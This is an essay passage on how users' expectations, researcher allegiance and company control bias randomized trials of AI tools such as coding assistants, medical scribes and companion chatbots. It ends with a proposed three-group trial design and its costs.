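Kosch and colleagues also found that people who expected more from the AI did relatively better with it (r = 0.28). The story had no average effect on performance, but the sample was too small to show whether this conflicts with the correlation. The story raised people's numerical predictions by 0.32 standard deviations, so if the correlation were causal, performance should rise by only 0.32 × 0.28, or about 0.09 standard deviations. An experiment with 75 people would have about a 12% chance of detecting that.

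One experiment did find that people performed better when they were told an AI was adjusting their task. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), Kloft, Welsch and colleagues attached skin sensors to people and told them that an AI would use the readings to set the pace of a task in which they identified letters flashed on a screen. Half heard that the system had improved earlier users' performance, and half heard that it had made performance worse, raised stress and was unreliable. Both groups expected to do better with it. With the AI supposedly on, people responded in 604 milliseconds on average, compared with 611 with it off, and 90.1% of their answers were correct, compared with 89.4%. Which description they had heard made no difference to their speed or accuracy.

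Kloft and colleagues' study is weak evidence of a placebo response. The reported effect on speed was 0.12 standard deviations. In a simple comparison of the 58 people in this analysis, that gives a t-value of 0.12 × √58, or about 0.9, when statistical significance requires about 2. Kloft and colleagues got a clearer result by analysing more than 22,000 responses with a model that allowed for differences in people's overall speed but not in how the fake AI affected them. Only 27 of the 64 participants fully believed in the AI, and the effect was no larger in believers than in doubters, which is odd if belief caused it.

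The finding about expectations is stronger. In an online follow-up with 90 people, everyone read the negative description, and about half had to answer questions correctly to show they understood it. Even they expected to work faster and perform better overall with the AI, though they no longer expected more correct answers. Researchers therefore can't assume that a modest or discouraging description will remove people's optimism about AI.

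In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) used working chatbots but varied what people were told about them. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 310 people talked to a mental health companion for about half an hour. Each person had first been told either that it had no motives, that it cared about them or that it would try to manipulate them. Of those told it was caring, 88% believed it, compared with 44% of those told it was manipulative.

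About half the participants talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model. On a seven-point scale, those told that it was caring rated its mental health advice at 4.5, compared with 3.7 for those told that it had no motives (d ≈ 0.44). The others used ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, and rated its advice at between 1.1 and 1.3 whatever they had been told. So a description can improve people's opinion of a passable chatbot, but may not if the chatbot is very bad. Some of the difference for GPT-3 could be a demand effect, since people who have just heard that a chatbot cares can easily guess how they are expected to rate its empathy.

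MIT News also reports a feedback loop in which people who believed the chatbot was caring wrote more positively, which made its replies more positive. If so, expectancy would change the treatment itself. The supplementary data support this only in part. Conversations became more negative among GPT-3 users who thought the chatbot was manipulative, but the messages of users who thought it was caring showed no significant trend. The analysis also grouped people by what they came to believe, not by what the researchers had told them, so some may have decided the chatbot was manipulative because it gave them unpleasant replies.

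A more recent experiment used a computer mouse. von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, asked 28 students to click on targets under three conditions. In one, the students knew that the mouse was ordinary. In the others, they heard that an AI was predicting their movements, or that an AI was adapting the mouse to signals from a sensor under their other hand. The mouse was the same throughout. The task relied on Fitts' law, which relates the time needed to hit a target to

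difficulty = log₂(2 × distance / width)

Each doubling of the distance, or halving of the target's width, adds the same amount of time. Dividing difficulty by time gives a single score for speed and accuracy, in bits per second.

| | Ordinary mouse | "Predictive AI" | "AI with sensor" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected performance (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Measured performance (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
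| Missed clicks | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Workload afterwards (0 to 100, lower is easier) | 39 | 38 | 36 |
| Usability afterwards (0 to 100) | 83 | 83 | 73 |

Only the difference in expectations was clearly significant. The lower usability score for the sensor was significant in one test but not in the one better suited to the data. In interviews, students still described the "predictive" mouse as smoother and faster, and none suspected a trick. The experiment was too small to detect effects below medium size, so a tiny gain in performance remains possible.

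Together, these experiments suggest that people's expectations are easy to change, but that changing them only sometimes affects ratings and seldom affects performance. Expectations are therefore less likely to bias a trial that counts solved problems than one that asks people whether AI helped them. However, all of the experiments used short tasks, and none measured depression or loneliness. Expecting to benefit might improve someone's mood over six weeks more than it improves their clicking speed over a few minutes.

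### METR's trials of software developers

Becker and colleagues tested expectations in skilled work that the participants cared about. Their 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They listed real tasks, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they were free to use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

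Here are the forecasts and results for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
| --- | --- |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Measured result | 119 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |

The 95% interval for the measured result runs from 102 to 139 minutes. The experts made the least accurate forecasts, even though Becker and colleagues offered to pay them for accuracy. The developers could predict which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the real times, but they were wrong about how AI would change those times.

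The measured result comes from the developers' own records of how long each task took. They recorded longer times with AI, yet concluded at the end that it had saved them time. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and more of it writing prompts, waiting for replies and checking them. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which they may have mistaken for working faster.

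Becker and colleagues list over-optimism about AI as a likely cause of the slowdown, presumably because developers kept turning to AI when it didn't help. A placebo response would have made them faster. Some developers also said the experiment had led them to use AI more than usual, which is a demand effect, but they slowed down about as much as the others.

The slowdown applies to experienced developers working on large, familiar projects, and it does not reflect the effect of current tools. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). AI cut the time per task by 18% among the ten returning developers, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. Among the 47 new developers, it cut the time by 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

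METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to give up AI for half their tasks.

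A trial can miss much of AI's benefit if developers hold back tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them but doesn't affect the rest. AI then saves 2.5 hours out of ten, or 25%. If the developer holds back three of the tasks that AI would speed up, only two of the seven submitted tasks benefit, and the trial shows a saving of 1 hour out of seven, or 14%. Random assignment can't fix this because it applies only to the tasks that the developer submits.

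Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Reluctance in a control group usually makes AI look better, but here it could make AI look worse. If developers abandoned the slowest tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it was.

METR's argument assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI would speed up most. In the first trial, they were wrong about whether it sped them up at all. If their expectations were still that inaccurate, the missing tasks might not be the ones where AI helps most. A larger speed-up is still likely, because METR also bases its view on conversations with the developers and the tools had improved since the first trial, but its size is uncertain.

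### Expected and measured savings in other work

*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews similar gaps in medicine. AI "scribes" listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. In a study of 252 physicians, 86.5% thought their scribe had reduced the time they spent on documentation, but these physicians were no more likely than the others to have a measured reduction. Greater use of the scribe was associated with slightly less time spent on notes. A study that relied on the doctors' impressions would therefore have correctly concluded that scribes can save time, but it would have misidentified which doctors saved time.

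Product claims can also create expectations that trials don't meet. Microsoft advertised that its DAX Copilot scribe saves five minutes per consultation. In a trial with 238 physicians, DAX reduced the time spent on notes by only 1.7%, which was not statistically significant, while a rival scribe called Nabla reduced it by 9.5%. But the physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits. If all of Nabla's savings came from those visits, it reduced the time spent on their notes by nearly 30%. The trial results include visits without a scribe, so they don't measure the same thing as the advertised figure, as Lobentanzer partly acknowledges.

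People sometimes underestimate how much AI helps them. In an experiment with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, developers completed a simple, standard programming task 56% faster but guessed that they had gained only about 35%. This result contradicts Lobentanzer's description of the gap between expectation and reality as "directionally consistent". Researchers therefore can't correct people's own estimates by subtracting a fixed amount.

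### What researchers can hide from participants

Hiding whether someone has a chatbot is nearly impossible, but researchers can often hide which chatbot it is.

| Difference between the groups | Can researchers hide it? |
| --- | --- |
| AI or no AI | Almost never, if people talk to it |
| AI or web search | No |
| AI or a human, by text | Sometimes |
| One model or another | Usually, with the same interface |
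| One system prompt or persona or another | Often, if the replies don't give it away |
| Memory of earlier conversations or none | Only if the chatbot doesn't mention what it remembers |
| A background function that is on or off | Often, as the sham-AI experiments show |

Researchers can easily disguise a model, as Klesel and Messer (2026) did in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*. People chose between two versions of a fictional chatbot, one with five stars for performance and one with three. Both were GPT-4o mini. Among 173 people who also saw energy labels, 68 chose the three-star version, which had the better energy label. These 68 reported lower satisfaction than the other 105 (a median of 5.3 compared with 6.0), although both groups wrote a similar number of prompts of similar length.

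Participants chose their own version, and people who prefer an efficient model may also be harder to please. Randomly assigning participants to the labels would remove this confound. If labels do affect satisfaction, a company that compares its "pro" and "mini" models under those names will get satisfaction results that partly reflect the names.

The trial of ChatMind against ChatGPT could have used this kind of blinding by showing both sets of replies in the same plain interface, without brand names. This would have made the comparison of replies fairer, but it would also have removed ChatMind's own screens and exercises, which may be part of what helps.

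Blinding can fail if one model is much slower or has a recognisable style. Participants may also guess which model they have from how well it works, in which case a correct guess could be a result of the model's benefit rather than a cause of it. Many trials ask whether people are better off with a chatbot than without one, and participants in those trials can't be blinded. Researchers then have to measure what each group expected and use outcomes that expectations are less likely to affect.

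### When expectancy is part of the product

Some people object that researchers shouldn't try to remove expectancy at all. People who use the product outside a trial also hope it will help, and if that hope helps them recover, the recovery is still real. A trial that removes this effect would then underestimate how much the product helps people.

This is right when the question is what happens to people who are offered the product as it is sold. In the earlier invented example, a chatbot's users improved by 6 points, 1 of which came from expecting to get better. If a health service offers the chatbot to people who would otherwise get nothing, they gain that point too, provided that their mood really improves and they expect as much from the chatbot as the trial's users did. But any equally convincing app would produce the same point, so that point doesn't justify paying for this chatbot in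 particular.

The objection doesn't apply to questions about what a particular model, prompt or technique contributes, or to answers that people give only to please the researchers. It also gives little reassurance to an employer who pays for a coding tool because staff believe it saves them time, if their work takes longer. When people's hope depends on a false label, as with the mouse, counting the benefits of that hope would reward the company for misleading them.

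In studies of harm, users' expectations can make them feel worse. Suppose people read that chatbots make their users lonely, and then feel lonelier when they use one. Their loneliness is real, and a study of how users are doing should count it. But if the warning caused it, making the chatbot less engaging would not help them.

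## Designs that reduce these biases

Researchers can reduce most of these biases with designs that other fields already use. These designs usually require more participants and give the developer less control.

### Comparisons that separate the explanations

A trial with several control groups prevents a company from basing its claim on one convenient comparison. The ChatMind trial, for example, found a benefit over questionnaires but no clear benefit over ChatGPT. Adding a third group of the same size to a two-group trial requires 50% more participants. It also adds statistical tests, so researchers should specify the main comparison in advance.

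A matched chatbot control separates the effect of one feature from the effects of attention, novelty and hope. Researchers give both groups a chatbot with the same model, interface and name, but remove the feature they are testing, such as memory or a therapy technique, from the control version. Most participants can't tell which version they have, so both groups should expect about the same benefit. The UK AI Security Institute's comparison of GPT-4o with and without personal information was convincing for this reason. But the difference between two similar chatbots is usually small, so researchers need far more participants to detect it. A matched chatbot also can't replace a group with no chatbot, because comparing the two versions doesn't reveal harms that both cause equally.

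### Measuring expectations and outcomes

When participants know which group they are in, researchers can still measure what each group expects. The best time to ask is after people learn what they will get and before they start using it. Attitudes to AI measured before random assignment should be similar across groups, so they can't show how learning the assignment changed expectations. Answers given after use begins would partly reflect how well the chatbot is working.

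If the chatbot group's expectations are 0.5 standard deviations higher than the control group's, the correlation found in psychotherapy suggests that expectancy could account for about 0.09 standard deviations of the measured effect. Subtracting that would leave most of an effect of 0.5 but almost none of an effect of 0.1. The sham-AI experiments suggest that questions about expectations detect real differences. Measuring expectations doesn't remove their influence, though, and participants may guess from the question what the researchers hope to find. Asking only a random half of each group would show whether the question changes the results.

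Measuring behaviour reduces the errors found in self-reports, such as when developers in METR's study misjudged their own speed. A study of loneliness could count how often people meet friends, using diaries or, with permission, phone records. Collecting this data costs money and intrudes on participants' privacy. It also doesn't measure loneliness itself, because someone can feel less lonely without meeting friends more often.

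Blinded assessors help when the outcome needs judgement. An interviewer who doesn't know who had the chatbot can rate each participant's mood, and graders can score essays with the names removed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends shuffling the work, removing anything that identifies the group, and checking that graders agree, with a suggested minimum of 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Blinding fails if a participant mentions the chatbot or an essay sounds like one wrote it. It also can't correct for what participants themselves believe. The researchers interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) regarded blinded assessors and analysts as only a partial solution.

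### Keeping the product still

If a company changes a chatbot during a trial, researchers may not know what they tested. One expert in Paskov and colleagues' study noticed "a lot more refusals from the same exact model" while planning an experiment, and could no longer get the earlier version. Meta's emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm during the 2020 election experiments caused a similar problem.

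Researchers can keep the model from changing during a trial by using a snapshot, a copy that the company agrees to leave alone until the trial ends. The agreement also has to cover the system prompt, safety filters and connected tools, because a change to any of them can alter the replies. If the company must fix something dangerous, it should tell the researchers and apply the fix to every affected group at once. Paskov and colleagues point out that a simultaneous update can keep the comparison between groups fair, but the trial then measures a changing product instead of a single version. Companies have to pay to keep old models running, and the result may describe a version that nobody uses any more.

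### Commitments before the results

Preregistration works only if someone compares the paper with the plan, and it doesn't prevent researchers from choosing a weak control. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data and promises to publish the results whatever they are. This extra review can take months, but reviewers can object to a weak control while there is still time to replace it, and the company can't suppress a disappointing result. In psychology, registered reports support their hypotheses much less often than ordinary papers do, though part of the reason may be that researchers choose this format for ideas they are less sure of.

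Having an outside team analyse the data keeps the developer's hopes from influencing decisions such as how to handle people who drop out. The company can send the data with the groups labelled only A, B and C, and reveal which group is which after the analysts finish. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites research in the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original study, but only 34% closely matched its numerical estimate. An outside analyst therefore matters most when a claim depends on the size of an effect. Even a perfect analysis can't fix a poor control condition, and the company has to pay for the work and find a safe way to share private conversations.

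Publication rights address unpublished trials. Before the study starts, the company signs a contract that lets the researchers publish any result. The company can have a short period to check the paper for private data or security risks, but it cannot veto publication. One of Paskov and colleagues' experts mentioned such contracts as a solution, but the paper warns that researchers who depend on a developer may be unable to demand one. Nobody has measured how much these contracts change the published record on AI. A contract covers only the studies that a company agrees to start, so it is also useful to publicly register every trial, including pilots.

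Researchers can use a statement of allegiance to disclose their beliefs as well as their financial interests, though therapy researchers almost never write one. They could briefly state who built the product, what each researcher has argued in public and what effect each expects. A numerical prediction, such as "I expect d = 0.4", is more informative than a declaration of enthusiasm because readers can compare it with the result. Writing the statement takes little effort, but it doesn't remove the bias it discloses.

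In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who expect different results design one study together. They agree on the control, the main outcome and what each side would accept as evidence against its view. Each side can also set up its own condition, so that a researcher who favors the therapy chatbot doesn't write the prompt for its rival. There is little direct evidence that this reduces allegiance effects in trials. The paired therapy studies by rival teams are a reason to try the method but don't prove that it works, and the therapy trial whose sites declared different allegiances is a single case. Negotiation takes time, and the group may need a neutral person to settle disputes. Both sides may also share an interest in finding a large effect. For example, researchers who think companion chatbots cure loneliness and researchers who think they cause it would both be disappointed to find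 that they do very little.

### Two efforts to set standards in 2026

Research on AI's effects has no agreed rules for any of this. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 guidelines based on five principles. Four cover long-established questions about experiments: whether the outcome measures the right thing, whether the AI caused the difference, whether the result applies elsewhere, and whether the statistics support it. The fifth is that other people should be able to check the work.

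The framework sets a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about what AI causes, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05, because early false positives could mislead a young field. At this threshold, a study needs more participants to have the same 80% chance of detecting an effect.

| True effect (d) | People per group at p < 0.05 | People per group at p < 0.005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | about 63 | about 107 |
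| 0.4 | about 98 | about 166 |
| 0.3 | about 174 | about 296 |
| 0.2 | about 390 | about 670 |

Under the framework, researchers with no better estimate should plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4. Few existing studies are big enough to detect an effect of that size reliably. Paskov and colleagues found a median of 110 participants. With 55 people in each of two groups, a study would have an 80% chance of reaching p < 0.005 only if the true effect were about 0.7.

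The stricter threshold makes sense when a company claims a benefit, but it could weaken studies of danger. In the earlier hypothetical trial, where 25% of novices succeed at a dangerous task with AI and 5% without it, the chance of a significant result would fall from 95% to about 80%. A developer could then report "no significant uplift" more often. The framework partly guards against this by treating p-values as degrees of evidence instead of a pass or fail, requiring confidence intervals, and suggesting equivalence tests for small or absent effects. However, it should require an equivalence test for any claim of safety.

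*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes from trial runs with volunteers that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes the way people work. It rejects the emphasis on statistical power and says formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for these studies. It also argues that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Detailed description is valuable in a small study, especially if it reveals why people got stuck. But it relies heavily on the observers' interpretation, so their expectations can influence the result more, and a company can still present a reassuring description as evidence of safety.

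For transparency, the framework distinguishes four levels.

| Level | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Researchers report what they did, including the model version and prompts |
| Sharing | Other people can get the data, code and materials |
| Verification | An independent party confirms that these are complete and that the code runs |
| Repeatability | Other teams rerun the analysis, try different analyses or repeat the study with new people |

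Researchers should make stronger claims only as the evidence passes more of these checks. The last check, replication, may be difficult for a trial of a commercial chatbot because nobody can repeat the trial exactly after the company withdraws the model.

The detailed guidelines include some of the measures suggested by this comparison with psychotherapy. Researchers must specify and justify their control condition, which may be no tool, a placebo interface with the AI switched off, another tool or standard practice. They should also disclose both financial and non-financial interests, count free access to a company's model as support, and document who had authority over design, analysis and publication. These disclosure rules are good, but a company could satisfy them by stating that it made every decision itself.

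The guidelines also have gaps. They recommend measuring attitudes to AI before assignment, but not expectations afterwards, although the framework lists disappointment, extra effort and guessing the hypothesis among the threats to a trial. No guideline guarantees researchers the right to publish or recommends collaboration between people with opposing views. The list of controls doesn't distinguish a waitlist from a group that will never get the tool. Another guideline recommends offering AI to the control group after the study, for fairness, which makes that group a waitlist if participants hear about the offer at the start.

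Nobody has yet tested whether following the framework improves research. The team presents it as a design aid for researchers but calls for expert review and pilot testing before anyone uses it to design studies or inform policy. The team also disclosed that Claude, Anthropic's AI, suggested some of the candidate principles and guidelines, which people then selected and revised.

Paskov and colleagues drew on researchers' experience rather than existing rules, identifying nine challenges and nine possible solutions from interviews in July and August 2025. The interviewees proposed standard tasks that many teams could share, training so that participants can use AI properly, and secure access for outsiders to fixed model versions. To limit contamination, they suggested laptops that block AI sites. They also suggested an "amnesty" after the study, when people in the control group can admit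 to using AI without penalty, which should give more accurate data on who used it. Some would then remove the participants who broke the rules, but this undoes the random assignment.

One expert also suggested that when a company can't give a new feature to everyone at once, it could compare the people who get it early with those who get it late. This is cheap and involves real users. It works best if the company chooses the order at random, but users who know the feature is coming may behave like people on a waitlist.

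The interviews leave the problems of expectancy and allegiance mostly unsolved. Paskov and colleagues connect only one of the nine solutions with expectancy. That solution is analysis after the event, which can't examine expectations that nobody measured. Allegiance and conflicts of interest are not among the nine challenges, perhaps because so few of the experts came from industry.

### Studies run by laboratories

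A developer has good reasons to study its own products, since it knows how they work, has the usage logs and can keep a model version available. It can contribute this knowledge and access without also choosing the comparison, holding the only copy of the data or deciding whether the results are published.

Someone outside the company should have to agree to the control condition and main outcome, because these choices alone can determine the result. The company should still choose its product's settings, so that it can't later blame a poor result on incorrect use. A university or other independent institution should hold the group assignments and receive the data as it comes in. If the company holds the data and sends a selection at the end, outside analysts have to trust that selection.

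The company's product team should have no power to stop publication. Some details of a study of dangerous uplift may have to remain secret, but Paskov and colleagues point out that secrecy can be partial. Researchers can give officials the full report and publish a version without the dangerous details. That version should still include the control condition, the number of participants and the confidence interval, none of which would normally help anyone make a weapon.

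### Studies run by outsiders

Some outside evaluators depend on developers for fees as well as for permission to test new models, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism. Companies could pay into a common fund that assigns evaluators to them, or sign contracts that cover several models, so that an evaluator's future work doesn't depend on a single report. Researchers can also avoid relying on developers by buying ordinary accounts, but then they can't test unreleased models or keep the model version constant.

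Evaluators should disclose any money, free access or computing credits they receive, and say whether the company could have refused the study. They should also disclose which results their other funders would prefer. A charity that campaigns against companion chatbots, for example, may want an alarming result as much as the chatbot's maker wants a reassuring one.

An evaluator who expects harm can design the study to limit the influence of that expectation. The evaluator should test the product with its normal settings on ordinary users, or state clearly that the study tests a worst case. The study plan should specify what result would count as evidence of no serious harm and commit the team to publishing that result. A colleague who thinks the product is harmless should review the plan, because they are more likely to notice a prompt that provokes bad behaviour or a control condition so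 pleasant that it makes the product look worse by comparison.

### The December 2026 auditor commitments

Six American companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed to hire an external auditor for a different purpose, "to monitor model safety", by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and to aim for a board committee meeting on compliance by then. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

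The promises carry out an accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September. According to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the accord's controls concern "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and models that break into computer systems. The auditor's job is to assess whether these controls work as intended. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

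None of the published terms mention users' loneliness, beliefs, learning or work. The word "like" allows a company to include them but doesn't require it to. The audits could cover studies of dangerous uplift, because companies may use these studies to decide whether a model needs stronger biological safeguards. Even then, an auditor could confirm that the company followed its procedure without checking whether the study had enough participants or a suitable control. Each company also hires its own auditor, so auditors still depend on fees from the companies they audit.

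### A companion chatbot study, redesigned

In an invented example, a company wants to claim that its companion chatbot relieves loneliness. It recruits 126 people through its own newsletter, gives half of them the chatbot for four weeks and puts the other half on a waiting list. Employees design the study, send the reminders and analyse the results. People in the chatbot group rate their loneliness straight after a chat. The company finds an effect of 0.5 and announces that its product works.

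A fairer version has three groups and recruits through general advertisements.

| Group | What people get for four weeks | What the group is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companion | The product as the company sells it | Shows how users of the product fare |
| Plain chatbot | The same model, interface and reminders, without the companion's personality or memory | Shows whether the companion features add anything |
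| No chatbot from the study | Ordinary life, with the same questionnaires and payment | Shows whether the product does good or harm |

The researchers do not promise the third group access to the product later. If an ethics committee wants this group to get the product eventually and accepts a delay, the researchers can announce the offer after the last questionnaire. People in all three groups may keep using other AI tools, since the trial measures what the product adds to ordinary life, but the researchers record this use. Both chatbot groups hear the same description of what they will get.

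| Time | Measure | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before assignment | Loneliness, social contact and use of AI | Records each person's starting point |
| After assignment, before the first chat | Expected change in loneliness | Shows whether the groups hope for different things |
| End of week 4, a day after the last chat | Loneliness questionnaire (the main outcome) | Avoids measuring only the brief relief after a chat |
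| End of week 4 | Diary of time with other people, and an interview with a blinded assessor | Checks the questionnaire against other evidence |
| Week 8, a month after access ends | The same measures | Shows whether any benefit lasts and whether people miss the chatbot |

The researchers also count how many people in each group become clearly lonelier, because an average improvement can hide harm to a minority.

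| Task | Who does it |
| --- | --- |
| Choosing the control groups and main outcome | The company and a university team that doubts the product, by agreement |
| Setting up the companion | The company, which then freezes the version |
| Setting up the plain chatbot | The university team, with the same time and technical help |
| Recruiting and reminding participants | University staff, with one script for everyone |
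| Assigning people and holding the data | An independent trials centre |
| Analysing the data | A statistician who doesn't know which group is which |
| Publishing | The university team, after the company has 30 days to flag private data |

The number of participants a study needs depends on the smallest effect that matters. The table assumes that a fifth of participants drop out and that recruiting each one costs $100, a made-up figure.

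| Design | People who must finish | People to recruit | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original waitlist trial, to detect d = 0.5 | 126 | about 160 | $16,000 |
| Three groups, to detect d = 0.5 | 189 | about 240 | $24,000 |
| Three groups, to detect d = 0.2 | about 1,170 | about 1,460 | $146,000 |
| Three groups, to detect d = 0.2 at p < 0.005 | about 2,000 | about 2,500 | $250,000 |

The third group itself adds only about $8,000. Most of the extra cost comes from the larger groups needed to detect the smaller effect expected against a strong control. The trial would have only about a 20% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two chatbots with 63 people per group, compared with an 80% chance with about 390 per group.

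The company might try to save money by making the group without a chatbot smaller. If 390 people finish in each chatbot group, 35 people in the group without one would be enough to detect a benefit of 0.5 standard deviations. But the trial would then have only about a 20% chance of detecting that the product makes people lonelier by 0.2 standard deviations. A full-sized group makes the trial useful for detecting harm as well as benefit.

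Suppose the companion group ends up less lonely than the group without a chatbot, but no less lonely than the plain chatbot group. The company can say that its product helps, but it has no evidence that the personality and memory it charges for add to the benefit. To claim that the two chatbots work equally well, within a margin of 0.2, it would need about 430 people per group. If both chatbot groups end up lonelier than the group without one, the company has found a harm that comparing only the two chatbots would have missed.

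### Objections

Models change faster than trials finish. Recruiting 1,460 people and following them for eight weeks could easily take a year, and the company might have released two new models by then. Paskov and colleagues describe this as a conflict between speed and rigour, and recommend combining trials with forecasting and other methods when a decision can't wait. Their experts noted that a team can't rerun a human study on a new model as it would a benchmark. This problem is most serious when studying abilities that improve quickly. A question about a lasting feature, such as whether memory makes people more attached to a chatbot, should stay relevant for longer. Researchers can keep the protocol, ethics approval and recruitment system ready so that the next trial starts sooner.

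Outsiders may lack the access and skill to run a fair test. An expert from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that complete novices may show little uplift because they don't know how to use the tool, and that the same people might do much better after six months of learning. An outside team could miss this and wrongly conclude that a model is useless or safe. This is a good reason to involve the developer in setting up the product and training participants, but not to let it choose the control or withhold the results.

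Strict rules may mean fewer studies. In the example, the trial that can detect small differences costs about nine times as much as the original, which is more than a small company or a doctoral student can pay. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* acknowledges this burden but argues against a lighter version, because the guidelines depend on each other and strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another. It proposes lowering the cost with templates, sample-size calculators and training instead. Requiring every guideline seems too strict for early work. A small team can record the model version, ask about expectations, disclose its allegiances and publish its result for very little money, as long as it calls the study a pilot and makes no claim that needs a larger study.

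Companies could also reduce costs by sharing control groups. If five makers of companion chatbots each ran the three-group trial, about 5,850 people would have to finish. One joint trial with five products, one plain chatbot and one group without a chatbot would need about 2,730. It would also prevent any company from choosing a weaker control than its rivals. However, the plain chatbot could match each product only roughly, since the five may run on different models, and the companies would have to accept a public ranking.
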